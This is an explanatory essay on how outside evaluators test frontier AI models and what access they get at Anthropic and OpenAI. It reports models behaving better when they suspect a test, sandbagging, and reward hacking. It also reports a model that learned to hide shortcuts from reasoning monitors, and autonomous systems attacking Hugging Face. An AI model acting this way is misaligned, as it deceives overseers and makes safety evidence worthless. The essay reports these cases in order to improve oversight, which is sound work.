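Test scenarios often look artificial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. It probably suspected a test in more of them, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's researchers looked in the model's activations for signs that it was treating a situation as a possible test without mentioning this in its output. They found internal features for fake or suspicious content that had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed signals of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so some of its good behaviour had depended on treating the situation as a possible test. Anthropic still described the model as its most aligned up to then.

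A simple formula shows what this does to a test score:

measured rate = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀

Here s is the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, m₁ is how often it misbehaves in those cases, and m₀ is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model suspects a test in 60% of cases and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The measured misbehaviour rate is then 2%. If the model never suspects a test when dealing with real users, its rate in use is 5%. Suppose the next version suspects a test in 80% of test cases and is otherwise the same. Its measured rate falls to 1%, which looks like an improvement, although nothing has changed for users.

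Researchers can estimate m₀ by suppressing the suspicion. But as in a steering audit, the altered activations may be ones that no real input would produce. To check whether this distorts the estimate, researchers can make an equally large change in an unrelated direction and see whether that also makes behaviour worse.

A model that recognises a test can also look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines "sandbagging" as deliberately underperforming, or hiding abilities, when a model detects a test. OpenAI let several outside testers read its models' written reasoning, partly so that they could spot sandbagging.

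The problem persists with newer models. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR judged the risk low but worried that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the evidence for its good behaviour.

The same thing could distort tests for discrimination. Karvonen and Marks found large hiring gaps only after they added realistic company details to the prompt. A model that classified the bare prompt as a fairness test would produce that pattern, though their results don't show whether this was the cause. O'Neil's method largely avoids the problem because it uses records of real decisions, but it can't be applied until those records exist.

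### Google's accidental penalty

Evaluators rely heavily on the reasoning that current models write before they answer. This reasoning may show explicitly that the model is about to take a shortcut, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. But how much it reveals depends on how the developer trained the model.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a clear improvement to an evaluator who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

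What such an evaluator counts is

visible shortcuts = shortcuts taken × share mentioned

and the count falls if either factor does. In an invented example, a model takes 100 shortcuts both before and after a penalty, but mentions 80 of them before and 40 after. The visible number halves while the model behaves exactly as before. A penalty on the reasoning encourages this, because a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

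An evaluator who knew about the penalty would have had good reason to check the finished work against the task rather than trust the model's reasoning. To learn about the penalty, the evaluator would have needed a training record but no analysis of activations.

Ordinary training may also make good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over what the user asked for. Such a model may do very well on any test that resembles its training.

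### Who gets access, and to what

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argued against this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that models can recognise tests, that a model can do damage inside the company long before release, and that safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. In its main example, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face too early in development for a test of the final model to catch the problem.

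In September 2026, after that attack became public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. Six METR employees work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

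OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of training changes, monitoring systems, some researchers |
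| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What a model's internals reveal about problems during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own interpretability tools |

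METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on another assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but is glad OpenAI is getting help with interpretability.

This is deeper access than most earlier evaluators had, but narrower than an employee's. Transluce says its six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because employees tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there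 are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's assignment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the four-month assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo may not be able to answer the questions it was brought in to answer.

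### What evaluators may publish

In 2025, the contract excerpts that OpenAI published required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything and treated any output of an unreleased model as confidential. Under the new agreements, evaluators write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information.

Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

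Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public version will list which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work, and it must approve the staff Transluce sends.

Even an evaluator with good access may be able to show the public very little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't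 discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

### How little of this concerns social effects

Most of this work is about loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against the people who are supposed to direct it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Apollo's published principles for such evaluations also deal with loss of control. Transluce's interest in manipulation comes closest to a social effect, since a manipulative chatbot can harm its users, but its pilot examines the quality of OpenAI's tests rather than effects on users.

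As described, none of the four OpenAI assessments measures what happens to job applicants, benefit claimants or students. This is understandable because the promises followed an attack by autonomous systems and a wave of public concern about catastrophes. But much of the same access would also help evaluators study social effects. Before the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, an evaluator who could see training changes and test results could have asked why OpenAI had added a signal for users' approval but no test for flattery.

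### From a pattern to a prediction

These arrangements and the cases behind them suggest a division of labour. Evaluators first use behavioural tests to find a pattern. Then they look for an explanation in the training records and the model's internals, and work out where else the pattern should appear if the explanation is right. Finally, they monitor the system in use to check whether the pattern appears there.

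Suppose a chatbot agrees with false statements more often than the previous version did. The tests alone don't show whether it has become less accurate in general or more likely to say what users want to hear. If the training records show that the developer gave more weight to users' ratings, that suggests the model will agree too readily when people want reassurance, for example about a plan to stop taking a medicine, but not when they ask it to check a sum. The evaluators record this prediction, then sample real conversations of both kinds. If the model wrongly agrees in 6% of the first kind and 1% of the second, the results support the explanation. If the rate is 6% in both, the evaluators need another explanation, and a fix aimed at the ratings would probably have failed.

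Internal evidence can help explain the behavior when the training records are inconclusive. In this example, researchers might suppress a signal for the user's approval and see whether the false agreement stops. But in the auditing experiments, internal tools mostly did no better than ordinary questioning. Training records were more useful in the cases of the health score and ChatGPT, and they are often easier to read.

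The order can change. Someone who learns of a new reward signal can design a test before anybody notices a pattern, and monitoring can reveal a problem that no test looked for. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) covers training, testing and monitoring in four claims that a developer should be able to support: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that its reasoning would reveal any attempt. Google's accidental penalty shows why the last claim needs its own check. If training has taught a model to leave things out of its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning may find nothing even when the model has tried to subvert its developers.

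Monitoring a model isn't enough to assess its social effects either. Logs can show that a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking a medicine, but not whether the person stopped. Evidence of such outcomes has to come from institutions such as hospitals and schools, or from trials run by researchers.

### Cost, independence and false confidence

Access of this kind is expensive. Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work on a single company. Cities and employers can't pay for a similar investigation of every system they buy. They rarely need one for a simple scoring model, because complete records and a few counterfactual tests reveal most of what matters. The expense is easier to justify for a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

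Money spent on internal analysis could instead fund more behavioural tests or follow-up with the people affected. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this trade-off as a risk of mechanistic interpretability, which it treats as one method among many.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators are supposed to see the evidence on the public's behalf, but that only works if people trust them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR, one of these evaluators, is not. He points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and to the office building it shares with some of them. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic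 could take away any authority it has.

He is right about authority, since the access rests on a company's promise, not on a law like the one in Illinois. The charge that METR can't be independent is less convincing. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic's research prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI without human help, and a lenient inspection would be unlikely to do that. Still, a company can end an arrangement after an unwelcome report, and evaluators know this when they write.

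The remaining danger is that people will trust a result more because somebody looked inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns of false confidence based on a partial or incorrect understanding of a model. Full access doesn't remove this risk. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. A company could then cite the evaluators in its offices as proof of safety, even if they had seen only one part of one model's training and never met any of the product's users.
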